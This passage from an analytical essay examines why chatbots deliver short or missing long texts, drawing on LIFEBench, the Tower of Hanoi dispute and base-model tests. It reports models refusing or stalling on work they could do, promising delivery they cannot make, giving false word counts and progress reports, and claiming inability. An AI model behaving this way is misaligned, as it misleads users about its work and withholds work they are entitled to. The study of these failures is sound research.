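| Instructions | 5.3% | 10.4% | 15.7% |
| Checking and rewriting | 3.4% | 2.3% | 7.7% |

The instructions nearly eliminated failures when the model could not act later, but they more than doubled over-refusal when it could. A company that used them to stop false deadlines might find its chatbot refusing work it could do. Rewriting causes fewer refusals but takes extra computation, and it only replaces a bad promise with an honest statement, so the reminder still isn't set.

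The percentages depend on the automatic checker, which was too strict. Two people labelled a sample of the small models' replies and often found an honest answer where the checker had found an empty commitment. Even if all such disagreements are counted as honest answers, and no failures that the checker missed are added, the failure rate is at least 31.5%. The figure for GPT-6.1 Sol is less reliable because that model was also the judge, so it graded its own replies.

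The test also differs from the reported cases in three ways. Each request was a single message with a sentence or two of context, so no user came back to ask where the work was. None of the five kinds of request was for long fiction. The user always raised the idea of acting later, whereas ChatGPT itself proposed the delay to Cicin-Sain. The study shows that models readily agree to delays they can't manage, but it doesn't explain why a model would suggest one.

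### How rare the promises were in ordinary chats

Tang and colleagues also searched 49,368 replies from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to real users in 2023 and 2024. These chatbots had no tools, so any promise to act later was empty. The checker flagged 2.7 empty commitments per 1,000 replies, but human reviewers confirmed only 7 of the 49 they checked. Most of the rest were plans for the same reply or promises inside text the user had requested, such as a character's line in a story. Corrected for these errors, the rate is about 0.39 per 1,000, or roughly one in 2,600 replies.

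That is rare, but most of those replies had nothing to do with long writing. Bai and colleagues found that roughly 1% of requests were for texts of over 2,000 words. If the same share applied here and every genuine empty commitment answered one of these requests, about 4% of long requests would have received one. The true share is probably lower, since some of the commitments may have answered other requests, such as those for reminders, though the checker may also have missed some promises. The logs therefore rule out the idea that these older chatbots usually answered long requests with false deadlines, but such replies could still have been frequent enough to produce a steady supply of anecdotes. The logs also end before most of the reported waits.

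### Losing count

A model might also stop too early, at 1,400 words for example, because it can't reliably track how much it has written. Zhang and colleagues tested this in LIFEBench by asking models to end each text with its actual word count. Most models wrote too much when the requested length was short and too little when it was long. In both cases, the count they reported was closer to the requested number than to the real one. The small model GLM-4-9B reported almost exactly the requested number, however much it had written.

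A model that reports 8,000 words after writing 2,000 has made a false report, but it may not have a better number. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that such a report could reflect either a lack of awareness or deception. The simplest explanation is that the model takes the number from the request, because a text that answers a request for 8,000 words normally has about 8,000 words.

Models can keep count over short stretches. In a second test, Zhang and colleagues told them to insert a marker after every 100 words. Most came close in shorter texts, and o3-mini and the reasoning version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet stayed close at every length tested, up to 8,192 words. In long texts, Qwen2.5-7B's markers were anywhere from 50 to 800 words apart. So losing count could explain some of Qwen's short answers, but not those of o3-mini, which often refused requests for exactly 8,192 words.

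Reasoning before answering is of limited help. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes wrote a draft in its reasoning, counted the words and revised the draft to fit the requested length. This worked to some extent for short texts but not for 8,192-word ones, where drafting and counting the whole piece is a long job.

The models' handling of the end token also suggests a limit. Zhang and colleagues gave four open models requests that differed only in the length asked for. Up to about 2,048 words, a lower probability of the end token generally went with a longer answer, as it should if the model is adjusting to the request. At very long lengths, this pattern broke down in all four models and often reversed. In two of them, even the pattern at shorter lengths appeared in only one of the two measures, so Zhang and colleagues treat the result as exploratory. If it holds, these models can adjust to the difference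 between 500 and 2,000 words but not to a request for 30,000.

Such a limit is real for the user, but it need not be permanent, since Bai and colleagues overcame it by retraining models. A model can be unable to write 10,000 words today because it was never trained to, so this view and the view that training favours short answers often describe the same fact.

### Claimed and achieved length

Models often stop far below their output limits. Zhang and colleagues asked each model for at least 32,768 words, or for about as much as its limit allowed if that was less. Even among the longest tenth of each model's answers, only seven of the 26 models consistently reached the target, all of them from the Claude and Qwen families. The Qwen models had an easier target because their limit was 8,192 tokens.

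They also report how far the models fell short at three lengths. The table converts some of those shortfalls into approximate average word counts, treating any answer above the target as exactly on target.

| Model | Asked for at least 8,192 words | At least 16,384 | At least 32,768 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7,000 | 11,500 | 12,100 |
| LongWriter-GLM4-9B | 6,300 | 8,000 | 8,500 |
| o3-mini | 7,200 | 4,600 | 1,000 |
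| o1-mini | 1,800 | 1,100 | 1,000 |

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro levelled off at about 12,000 words, although its output limit of 65,536 tokens would have held about 49,000. LongWriter-GLM4-9B, the small model that Bai and colleagues had trained on long examples, levelled off at about 8,500. A real limit should produce this pattern, since the models wrote more as the request grew until they could write no more.

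By contrast, o3-mini wrote about 7,200 words when asked for at least 8,192, but about 1,000 when asked for four times as much. A limit on ability can't explain that drop, because the model had already written seven times more. Zhang and colleagues attribute the shortfalls to inherent limits on generation, reasoning that most models stopped well below their caps. That shows the caps weren't responsible, but a model can also stop below its cap because it refused or because it has learned to finish early.

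### Five attempts at the same story

If a model has a fixed limit, it should reach roughly the same length on each attempt. He and colleagues tested this by giving each model every request five times. The requests were for 5 to 500 chapters, up to about 100,000 words in all, and covered stories, diaries, dialogues, computer code and mathematical formulas. The table shows some of the results for the 100-section story.

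| Model | Average length in words | Standard deviation in words | Average number of sections |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 959 | 326 | 7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,198 | 103 | 4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1,854 | 41 | 21 |
| LongWriter-8B | 6,320 | 2,866 | 45 |

None of them came near the 20,000 words requested. DeepSeek-V3's output length varied very little, which could reflect a firm limit or a strong habit. The output length of LongWriter-8B, another of the models that Bai and colleagues trained for long texts, varied by almost half of its average, so that average isn't a ceiling, and some of the short attempts must have had another cause. Longer stories weren't necessarily better. A model that graded them gave LongWriter-8B 66.7%, the lowest score in the comparison, and DeepSeek-R1 93.3% for a text about a fifth as long.

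He and colleagues describe two common failures. Some models stopped after a few sections, occasionally with a remark such as "I hope these sections are helpful." Others wrote the first few sections and then skipped to the last one. Models failed in about half of the cases with up to 50 sections, and every model failed beyond 50.

He and colleagues measured two small Qwen models' attention to the instructions as they wrote a diary in 40 sections. Attention is the mechanism that determines how strongly each earlier token influences the next one. Attention to the instructions rose briefly at the start of each new section. In Qwen2.5-3B, these peaks disappeared after about 1,500 tokens and the text began to repeat itself. In Qwen2.5-7B, an unusually large peak came at around token 750, just before the model skipped to the final section.

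This is some of the best evidence that a long text can fail because the model loses track of the task. But He and colleagues present it as a correlation, and attention to the instructions might fall because the model is already moving toward an ending. They also suggest that models stop early when the instructions drop out of an overfull context window. That is implausible for answers of about 1,000 words, which fill a tiny fraction of GPT-4o mini's 128,000-token window.

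### Quality at greater lengths

A model might reach the requested length and still be unable to do the job well. *LongWeave* (Xiao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested 23 models on seven kinds of task, each at four lengths from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. A program or another model could check the results, such as whether a biography included a given set of facts. DeepSeek-R1 had the highest average score, 54.56%, but its score fell from 63.86% on the shortest texts to 42.28% on the longest. GPT-4o's fell from 56.18% to 25.03%.

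The longer tasks were also harder because they required more material. An 8,000-token biography had to cover many more facts than a 1,000-token one. And when a task's score had several parts, one bad part lowered the whole score. The drop therefore doesn't show that length alone made the writing worse.

Xiao and colleagues looked more closely at 1,400 answers from Qwen3-32B. The most common problem, at 30.4% of failures, was that the model followed the easy instructions and ignored the harder ones. It may have been unable to meet the harder ones, although the same behavior would look lazy in a person. In another 17.0%, the model kept reasoning until it had too little space left for the answer, so the user didn't get a complete text even though the model had written a lot.

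These results provide little evidence about fiction because LongWeave hardly covers creative work, as Xiao and colleagues acknowledge. The biographies come closest to storytelling, and o3-mini scored 89.30% on them, far above its average of 47.97%. Models may be better at including the right facts in a long narrative than in a long sales report, but LongWeave doesn't test whether anyone would want to read the result.

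### Rushing to finish before space runs out

A model can also stop early because it misjudges how much room it has left. The best-known example comes from Cognition, the company behind the AI software engineering system Devin. *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* describes how Cognition adapted Devin to that new Anthropic model in September 2025. According to fischerafael, in *The model that learned to worry*, the company noticed that Sonnet 4.5 took shortcuts and wrapped up tasks too early when it seemed to be nearing the end of its context window. This behavior became known as "context anxiety".

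The model consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left, giving precise but incorrect figures. Cognition's remedy involved switching on a test version with a context window of a million tokens. That fits the idea that the model rushed because of its estimate, not because the work was too hard.

A learned routine would produce the same behaviour as the feeling that the word "anxiety" suggests. Kellogg (2025), in *Sonnet 4.5 is not fungible*, notes that the model summarised aggressively near the end of its context and saved its observations to files. Kellogg suspects that Anthropic trained the model on the working methods of Claude Code, its programming tool. Summarising is sensible when a long programming session is about to run out of space, because the work can continue from the summary, but it would be harmful if it began while there was still plenty of room.

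Something similar could happen to a novelist who has discussed a book with a chatbot for weeks in one conversation. The model might compress the last chapters because it estimates that little space is left, so the ending would suddenly feel rushed. This is unlikely to explain a short answer to a first request. A 10,000-word story fills just over 1% of a million-token window, so only a very inaccurate estimate would lead a model to shorten it for lack of space.

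Sonnet 4.5 seems to stop early because it underestimates how much room it has left. This is nearly the opposite of the error in LIFEBench, where models that had written too little reported that they had written more, and seem to have stopped because they overestimated their output. A user can test for Sonnet 4.5's error by asking for the same text in a new conversation. If the ending is no longer rushed, the length of the old conversation was probably the cause.

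### What current models can write

Most of these measurements are of models from 2025 or earlier, and the limits have risen considerably since then. Corn's second request to Claude produced about 48,000 words, four times the length at which Gemini 2.5 Pro levelled off. That is about 64,000 tokens, half of what Anthropic's current models can write in one answer. This is a single case, but no model in LIFEBench averaged close to that length.

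An agent, a model that works through a task in many steps with tools, can save each chapter to a file and start the next, so the output limit applies to each step and not to the whole book. It is then difficult to keep chapter 30 consistent with chapter 3. Agents can now work for long periods, at least on programming. In Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* (2026), Cognition's head of research, Silas Alberti, calls Claude Fable 5 the first Claude model he would trust to run overnight. Anthropic published this to promote its own product, and a program is easier to check than a novel because it can be run against tests. Even so, it is a striking change from Cognition's complaint, less than a year earlier, that a Claude model hurried to finish.

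A real limit therefore explains some of the older failures well, such as those of GPT-4 Turbo, but it explains most new ones poorly. A leading model that delivers 1,400 words in late 2026 has used less than 2% of its output limit, so it must have stopped for some other reason. But a thousand-page novel would still exceed that limit, and a model that explains this and begins with the first chapters is describing the limit accurately.

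## Could the model have done it? Tests that separate inability from unwillingness

Anyone can look up a model's output limit, but finding out what the model can write takes an experiment. One good 10,000-word story proves that a model can write one, but even a hundred failures don't prove that it can't, because it might have succeeded under other conditions. "Unwillingness" here loosely means any cause of failure that remains once a test has ruled out inability. This includes misplaced refusals and trained habits of brevity, neither of which requires the model to want anything.

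### The procedure

Suppose a researcher asks a model to write a story about a lighthouse keeper in 8,192 words, the longest length in LIFEBench's main test, and the model writes 1,400.

She should first rule out a cut-off by setting the output cap as high as the provider allows, leaving room for any reasoning, and checking why each answer stopped. She also has to check that the story would fit within the model's own output limit. Zhang and colleagues list a limit of 8,192 tokens, or about 6,100 English words, for Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, so none of the three could have written an 8,192-word English story in one answer.

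Next she sends the same request many times, because a model that usually stops early may continue on some attempts. If five attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence. That upper limit falls to 11% after 25 failures and 3% after 100.

She then labels each answer as a complete story, a cut-off, or one or more of declining, short delivery, empty commitment, false progress report and excuse. A keyword search is too unreliable for this. The labeller shouldn't know which version of the request produced each answer.

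After that she asks again with some help, trying one kind at a time:

- **An outline.** The model still has to write the whole story in one answer, but it no longer has to invent the structure. If it now reaches the full length, it could write that much all along, and may have lacked only a plan. A second version, in which the model writes its own outline first, would show whether it can also supply the plan.
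- **One section per request.** Each answer is now short, so this tests whether the model can write the parts.
- **A plain "continue" after it stops.** This adds no information about the plot. If new scenes follow, the model had not run out of story when it first stopped.

With an open model, the researcher controls the software that picks the tokens, so she can set the end token's probability to zero until the text reaches, say, 8,000 words. The model then has to keep writing. If it produces good new scenes, it had stopped early because the end token was too probable, not because it had run out of material. Loops and gibberish are harder to interpret, because the model may have already written a closing line, and its training contained few stories that continue after one. Resuming from the last scene before the ending would be a fairer test. If the model refuses the request, suppressing the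 end token only makes the apology longer. The researcher can instead begin the model's answer with the story's first sentence and see whether it continues.

Finally, someone has to judge the quality of the whole text, because a word count doesn't detect padding. The easiest way to fill 8,192 words is to repeat material, such as by describing the sea again in every chapter. One check is to cut a quarter of the text and see whether readers notice anything missing. Another is to ask for a detail that matters later, such as a key the keeper gives away in the second chapter and needs in the last.

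| Result | Most likely reading |
|---|---|
| Answers hit the cap | The setup stopped the story, so the test has to start again with a higher cap |
| 3 of 50 plain requests produce a good full-length story | The model can do it and usually doesn't |
| Full length only with someone else's outline | The model can write that much but may not be able to plan it |
| Good sections that contradict each other | The model can write the parts but perhaps not the whole |
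| "Continue" brings good new scenes | The first ending came before the model ran out of story |
| Full length, mostly repetition | The model can produce the words but not, so far, the story |
| Every version fails | Inability is the simpler explanation |

Of the test results, people are most likely to overrate a model's success at writing a story in parts. A model that writes eight good scenes of 1,000 words has not written an 8,000-word story if a character who drowns in the third is alive in the sixth with no explanation. If the researcher keeps the scenes consistent by reminding the model of the plot before each one, she is doing part of the task herself.

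### Why a length score is not enough

LIFEBench measures length with two formulas. The first, length deviation, is the gap between the words written and the words requested, as a share of the request:

length deviation = (words written − words requested) ÷ words requested

The second converts the deviation into a length score from 0 to 100. When the request names an exact length, the score is:

- 100 × e^(5 × deviation) if the answer is too short
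- 100 × e^(−2 × deviation) if it is on target or too long

Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. The score falls faster for answers that are too short because, Zhang and colleagues reason, a user can trim an overlong text but would have to write the missing part of a short one.

| Answer to a request for 8,192 words | Length deviation | Length score |
|---|---|---|
| A 30-word refusal | −99.6% | 0.7 |
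| A 2,000-word story | −75.6% | 2.3 |
| A 6,144-word story | −25.0% | 28.7 |
| A 10,000-word story | +22.1% | 64.3 |

The score puts a one-line apology and a complete 2,000-word story only 1.6 points apart on a 100-point scale. That is reasonable for measuring just how closely the length matched the request, but it makes the score nearly useless for telling whether a model declined or wrote too little.

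Average scores make it even harder to tell inability from unwillingness. When asked for 8,192 words, o3-mini scored 16.7 on average. It would have got the same score by writing about 5,260 words every time, which would suggest a limit on length. It could also have refused 84% of the requests in one line and met the other 16% perfectly, which would suggest that it can do the work but mostly declines. We know only from the labels that it refused about half of the time.

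Zhang and colleagues point out that length deviations can cancel out when averaged. If a user asks for 64 words and gets nothing the first time and 128 words the second, the deviations of −100% and +100% average to zero. The researchers therefore average the size of the deviation and ignore its direction. The score avoids this problem, but when the request is for "at most" a certain length, every shorter answer gets 100, so a model that refuses to write a story of at most 8,192 words gets full marks.

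Quality grades alone don't separate inability from unwillingness. Zhang and colleagues had language models grade texts at four lengths. o3-mini's average grade for relevance fell from 8.63 out of 10 at the second-longest length to 3.89 at the longest. Its writing probably didn't get much worse, since counting refusals in the average would produce the same kind of drop. GPT-4o still got 9.05 for coherence on the longest requests, even though its answers to requests for exactly 8,192 words missed the target by 86% on average. A short text is easier to keep coherent, so a model that stops early can still get a high grade.

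### What outlines changed

Zhang and colleagues ran one version of the outline test on four models, using creative tasks with a target of exactly 8,192 words. People wrote outlines that resembled a book's table of contents, and the models used these outlines to refine the request before writing the text.

| Model | Length score without outline | With outline | Average deviation without outline | With outline |
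|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 1.7 | 71.9 | 85% | 16% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9.2 | 66.6 | 57% | 9% |
| Doubao 1.5 Pro | 12.3 | 72.0 | 52% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 6.1 | 76.4 | 68% | 9% |

The scores rose by 57 to 70 points with no retraining. Without an outline, the best of the 26 models in LIFEBench scored only 39.4 at this length.

However, the scores without an outline are the models' averages over all four kinds of task in LIFEBench, including summaries, while the scores with an outline cover creative writing only. Models tend to do better on creative tasks, so part of the gain may come from the choice of task, but most of it can't. Creative tasks made up a third of the total, so a model's creative score without an outline could have been at most three times its average, and only if it had scored zero on everything else. Even then, the gains would be about 35 points for Doubao,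 39 for Gemini, 58 for DeepSeek-V3 and 67 for GPT-4o mini.

DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash have a listed output limit of 8,192 tokens, enough for about 6,144 English words, which would score 28.7. Half of LIFEBench's creative tasks are in English. If the outline test kept that mix, neither model could have averaged more than about 64 in single answers, even with perfect scores in Chinese. Both averaged more than that, so either the real limits were higher than the listed ones or the models wrote their texts over several answers. If they used several answers, the experiment combined an outline with writing in sections, and it can't show which of them helped.

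At least for GPT-4o mini, which had a limit of 16,384 tokens, the result is hard to reconcile with an inability to produce 8,192 words. The model had been writing about 15% of that length. But people supplied the structure, and a model that needs a person to plan its novel lacks a skill usually expected of novelists. Zhang and colleagues also report only lengths for this experiment, so the texts could have been long and dull.

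### Telling the model to be exhaustive

A smaller experiment changed the instruction instead of supplying a plan. In *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models*, Ma and Liu asked GPT-4o for a 1,000-word analysis of the economic effects of climate change. By default it wrote 326 words. When the system prompt also told it to be as detailed, exhaustive and lengthy as possible, it wrote 988. The DeepSeek model they tested went from 130 words to 712.

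GPT-4o wrote 988 words, so it could produce an analysis of about 1,000 words. Inability to write at that length therefore doesn't explain the 326 words.

However, Ma and Liu changed the temperature along with the instruction, so the experiment can't show which one made the difference. Temperature controls how much randomness the software uses in picking tokens. They set it to 0 in the default condition, which makes the model always pick the most likely token, and to 0.7 with the longer instruction. The instruction seems much more likely to be the cause, but temperature could matter too. At 0, a model stops as soon as the end token is the most likely one, while at 0.7 it may pick another token and continue. Testing all four combinations of instruction and temperature would have separated their effects.

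They also used only three prompts, none of them for fiction, and report a single word count for each condition. One prompt produced the opposite result. When asked for at least eight challenges in aligning AI with human values, GPT-4o listed five in 299 words by default, and wrote only 269 words when told to be exhaustive. With so few answers, it's impossible to tell whether this was an exception or ordinary variation.

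LIFEBench gives a reason to doubt that 326 words was typical. GPT-4o missed a target of exactly 1,024 words by an average of only 12% in that benchmark, and DeepSeek-R1 by 16%. Differences in wording, temperature or model version could explain the gap between the two studies, or Ma and Liu's default answers might have been unusually short. Their result is good evidence that a stronger instruction can sometimes triple the length of an answer, but not that models generally write a third of what people ask for.

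### The dispute over long puzzle solutions

The best-known argument about whether models can't or won't produce long outputs concerns puzzles rather than fiction. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested models that reason before answering, including o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. One of the puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, the shortest solution takes 2^n − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten. The models had to write out every move.

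Accuracy fell to near zero at around eight or nine disks. The models reasoned more as the puzzle grew, up to about that point, and then reasoned less, although they had plenty of tokens left. Shojaee and colleagues at Apple concluded that the models had reached a limit in their ability to reason. The drop in reasoning was most pronounced in o3-mini, whose answers in LIFEBench also got shorter when the requested length became very long.

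Goedecke (2025), in *The illusion of "The Illusion of Thinking"*, gave some of the same prompts to DeepSeek-R1 and read its reasoning. With ten disks, the model worked out that it needed 1,023 moves, wrote that listing them by hand was "impossible", and looked for a shortcut. Goedecke argues that beyond eight or nine disks, the test measures whether a model can find a shortcut rather than whether it can follow the procedure, because the model doesn't try to list every move.

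A second, more famous reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), quotes a model that broke off its list of moves "to avoid making this too long". Lawsen argues that a program that checks only for a complete and correct list can't distinguish a model that can't solve the puzzle from one that doesn't write everything out. He also noticed that some of the River Crossing puzzles the models failed had no solution. In these puzzles, pairs of people have to cross in a small boat, and a boat for three is too small once there are six or more pairs.

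The reply is a source to use with some caution, since Lawsen credits Claude Opus with most of the writing and acknowledges a calculation error in the first version. According to Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, Lawsen later said he had meant it as satire. The original study did include impossible puzzles, though, and Shojaee and colleagues restricted that part of the study to fewer than six pairs in a revised version.

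#### Did the models run out of room?

The models didn't run out of tokens at the sizes where they began to fail. Lawsen estimates ten tokens per move, so nine disks need about 5,100 tokens and a limit of 64,000 would be enough for twelve disks. A separate study, *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025), gave models 30,000 tokens for puzzles of up to eight disks and found no answers cut off. Lawsen accepts that the failures came well before the limit and infers that the models decided to stop, but they may instead have written the moves and got them wrong.

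Shojaee and colleagues found a good deal of evidence of inability. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with eight disks, the first wrong move typically came at around move 40 of 255, and with ten disks it came within the first 100 or so moves. A model that puts a large disk on a small one at move 40 isn't abbreviating. The models also failed on much shorter puzzles, including one whose solution takes 24 moves and a solvable River Crossing puzzle that takes 11. Tedium doesn't plausibly explain giving up on an 11-move puzzle, and Goedecke calls the shorter puzzles the best argument against his view.

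A sudden collapse doesn't necessarily mean that a model has reached the limit of its ability. If it gets each move right 99% of the time, it will solve five disks in 73% of attempts, seven in 28%, eight in 8% and nine in fewer than 1%, because each extra disk doubles the number of chances to make a mistake. Shojaee and colleagues checked whether randomness in picking tokens was to blame by setting DeepSeek-R1's temperature to 0 and changing nothing else. The model then failed every attempt at eight disks, where it had solved 18.2% with randomness. This rules out unlucky token picks as the main cause, but the model could still be making mistakes at a steady rate.

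Shojaee and colleagues took 25 samples for each size, but no whole number of successes out of 25 gives 18.2%, while four out of 22 does. They mention filtering out answers that didn't follow the requested format, which would explain the missing three. If the filter also removed answers that broke off with a remark about length, it removed the behaviour the two sides were arguing about.

#### Smaller steps and shorter answers

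Lawsen instead asked for a short program that would print all the moves for 15 disks. Several models wrote one correctly in under 5,000 tokens, though he ran too few trials to give a reliable rate. These models could write out the procedure, but that doesn't show they could carry it out for 32,767 moves without a mistake, just as a good outline doesn't show that someone can write the novel. Shojaee and colleagues had given models the procedure in the prompt, and the models still failed at about the same puzzle sizes.

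*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal et al., 2025) reports the equivalent of the section-by-section test, using the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. Each request asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only the next few moves, starting from the position it had last reached. Although no single answer was long, the model still began to fail at around eight disks, in ten trials per puzzle size. Two copies of the model working together did worse, struggling from four disks on, mostly because they moved disks back and forth without making progress. On solvable River Crossing puzzles, by contrast, the model succeeded with as many as 100 pairs when the boat held four.

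Dellibarda Varela and colleagues conclude that output length was only part of the problem. That seems right, although smaller steps don't stop errors from building up, since one bad move still ruins the whole attempt. *LEAD* (2026) is better designed to separate the causes. It gives the model the best strategy and asks for each move and the resulting position, so a researcher can see whether the model chose the wrong move or lost track of the disks. It also tests single moves on their own, where neither length nor earlier mistakes can interfere.

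The argument has continued with more puzzles, including nine kinds in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026). Both sides seem to have been describing real problems in the 2025 models, since some answers contained early mistakes and others stopped short. Nobody published a count of each kind of failure, though it would have answered much of the question.

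Errors don't compound in fiction as they do in the Tower of Hanoi, where one illegal move spoils the solution. A story can still work despite a weak sentence, so a model that can't list 1,023 correct moves may still be able to write 10,000 decent words. However, this ability is harder to test because no program can check the story.

### Designing a fair comparison

Answer lengths rarely follow a bell curve. If half of a model's answers are 30-word refusals and half are 8,000-word stories, the average is 4,015 words, which is close to none of them. A t-test on averages can still be valid with hundreds of answers, as it probably was in the December test, but the averages it compares may not resemble any actual answer. It is better to plot all the lengths and report the share of answers under each label, along with the median length of the real attempts.

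The labels also allow a simple statistical test. Suppose 3 of 20 plain requests produce a full story, compared with 11 of 20 requests with an outline. Fisher's exact test, which is designed for small counts, gives a probability of about 2% for a difference at least this large if the outline had no effect. A permutation test can compare the lengths themselves, whatever their distribution. It shuffles the answers between the two groups thousands of times and counts how often the shuffled groups differ by at least as much as the real ones. The Mann–Whitney test, another common choice, uses only the ranking of the answers by length, so one extremely long answer can't dominate the result.

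Neither test helps if all the answers come from one prompt. A thousand stories about the same lighthouse keeper would show precisely how the model handles that premise, but very little about how it handles novels in general. Twenty premises with ten answers each would be more informative, as long as the analysis compares the plain and assisted versions of each premise and doesn't treat the 200 answers as unrelated.

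It is hard to change only one cue at a time. Adding an outline also makes the request longer, and Zhang and colleagues found that 21 of 26 models followed length instructions less well when the text they had to continue was longer. An outline usually adds headings too. Asking one Gemini model for Markdown headings and lists raised its score by 26.6 points at 512 words and lowered it by 13.9 points at 2,048 words. A good control would therefore be a request of the same length and layout that contains background about lighthouses but no plot.

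The model also has to stay the same. Companies sometimes update a model without changing its name, so a researcher should use a dated version where one exists. Zhang and colleagues list the version of GPT-4o they tested, from 20 November 2024. DeepSeek's service offered only general names that pointed to the current version, so the researchers recorded which version that was. Even with a fixed version, the provider may change settings or hidden instructions. Mixing the plain and assisted requests in random order prevents such a change from affecting only one group.

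## Does the behaviour begin in pretraining or later?

The explanations differ over when in training the behaviour should appear. A base model has learned from human writing but has not been rewarded for short answers or trained to refuse requests. If chatbots stall because they imitate writers, a base model should sometimes stall too. If rewards or refusal training produce the behaviour, it should appear only during post-training.

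The test is harder to interpret than this suggests. If post-training selects one character from the many a base model can play, as one view holds, a courteous professional who misses deadlines might appear rarely in the base model's output and often in the finished assistant's, even though the model learned the character from human text in pretraining. An apology from a base model is also ambiguous, because the model's training text may include apologies written by other chatbots.

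### Four base models and 8,192 words

The most direct test is in an appendix to LIFEBench. Zhang and colleagues gave four open base models the benchmark's 360 tasks, each with a target of exactly 8,192 words.

| Base model | Average length in words | Direct refusals | Refusals with an attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,090 | 4.0% | 2.4% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 1,077 | 1.5% | 4.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 913 | 3.9% | 7.5% |
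| GLM-4-9B | 567 | 2.9% | 18.1% |

No model averaged more than about 13% of the target, and all four did worse than the corresponding assistants. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the short answers and refusals come mainly from pretraining, though post-training may make them worse.

The base models wrote less than the assistants, which is evidence against the view that post-training cuts long answers down. But after Bai and colleagues retrained GLM-4-9B on 6,000 long examples, it could write more than 10,000 words in one answer, so pretraining had evidently left it able to learn this quickly. Calling pretraining the root cause is therefore too strong, at least for length. Pretraining seems to leave models with a default of short answers, which post-training can keep or change.

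The evidence on refusals is thinner. Each model gave only about 5 to 14 direct refusals. About 65 of GLM-4-9B's answers were counted as refusals with an attempt, but that count depends on the keyword search, which can mistake a character's "I'm sorry" for a refusal. Zhang and colleagues also counted only words and refusals, so their test can't show whether base models promise to deliver a chapter later or claim to have finished one, the behaviours most like procrastination.

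### What the sample exchanges teach

A base model may not answer a request given on its own, so researchers often put a few sample exchanges before the request to make another answer the most likely continuation. Zhang and colleagues cite *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) for this method.

The default prompt in that paper could easily produce both refusals and short answers. It describes the speaker as a helpful, respectful and honest AI assistant that may decline controversial topics. One of its three sample questions asks how to torture a friend who stole money, and the answer begins with "I'm sorry to hear that" and declines to help. That answer is about 80 words, so it would count as a direct refusal under LIFEBench's rule.

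The instructions and all three exchanges total 671 words, so none of the sample answers is long. The choice of samples affects length. When Lin and colleagues gave the base model Llama-2-7b plain sample answers, it averaged 87 words on their test questions. With their own instructions and fuller, more structured samples, it averaged 200. This resembles what Bai and colleagues found when they varied the length of training examples, although Lin and colleagues did not retrain the model.

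Zhang and colleagues don't reproduce their prompt alongside the results, so they may have changed the samples. If they kept the default, each base model read an apology from an AI assistant just before the request for 8,192 words. The models' outputs were still several times longer than the samples, so the requested length had some effect. Repeating the test with one sample answer of 5,000 words and no refusals would show how much of the result came from the prompt.

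The format could also inflate the count of refusals because a base model that has finished a story may continue the pattern by inventing another question and answering it. Unless the software cuts the text off there, an apology in the invented exchange would make the whole output count as a refusal with an attempt. Someone could check this by reading GLM-4-9B's roughly 65 flagged answers.

### Apologies copied from machines

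All four base models came out after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, when chatbot answers began to spread across the web. A base model could therefore have learned from those answers to apologise for a missing story. The habit would then begin in pretraining but come from chatbots rather than people.

The closest evidence is about harmful requests rather than long writing. *Base LLMs refuse too* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) reports that three base models refused an average of 48% of 100 harmful requests, compared with 90% for the chat models built from them. Both groups refused 3% of harmless requests. One of the base models, Meta's first LLaMA, was trained on text collected almost entirely before ChatGPT existed, and it still refused about half of the harmful requests. This suggests that a base model can refuse without learning from chatbot apologies.

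The older model's refusals, though, were often short and blunt, while its chat version gave long moral explanations. When Kissane and colleagues strengthened the refusal signal inside the older base model, it often claimed that it didn't understand the request or wasn't capable of it, which they call "incompetent refusals". Chatbots make similar claims when asked to write novels. People who turn down work often say they can't do it, so the model may well have learned this from them, but LLaMA was weak and many of its answers made little sense.

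A comment on the same post reports a test of Pythia 12B, another base model whose training text predates ChatGPT. The model refused 13% of harmful requests when the prompt only labelled the user and the assistant. It refused all of them when the prompt also described a helpful, polite AI assistant, though the description didn't mention refusing. If one sentence about the assistant's manner can have this effect, the direct refusal rates of 1.5% to 4.0% in LIFEBench can't be treated as a fixed property of the base models.

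The label "base" is doubtful for some recent models. Commenters on the post pointed out that Qwen2's developers had included text generated by earlier Qwen models in its pretraining data, along with instruction data (requests paired with suitable answers). Its pretraining therefore included some of what models usually learn in post-training. If Qwen2.5's developers did the same, its refusals in LIFEBench are weak evidence about human writing.

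Mistral-7B-v0.1, the oldest of the four base models in LIFEBench, had the fewest direct refusals. This would be expected if base models learn to refuse from chatbot text, since older training data would contain less of it. But Mistral had only about nine fewer refusals than Llama, and the two models differ in many other ways. The wording of the refusals would be better evidence. A refusal that mentions "platform limitations" was probably learned from chatbot text, while an excuse about a sick child was probably learned from human writing.

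### Stopping because the text looks finished

Zhang and colleagues suspect that pretraining data contain too few long texts, which would make answers shorter even if the model had no habit of procrastinating. Suppose a collection consists of a thousand web pages of 800 words each and one novel of 100,000 words. The novel makes up 11% of the words but has only one of the 1,001 endings. A model trained on this collection would learn where texts end almost entirely from web pages. It might continue for a long time from the middle of a novel and still give a short answer when asked to write one.

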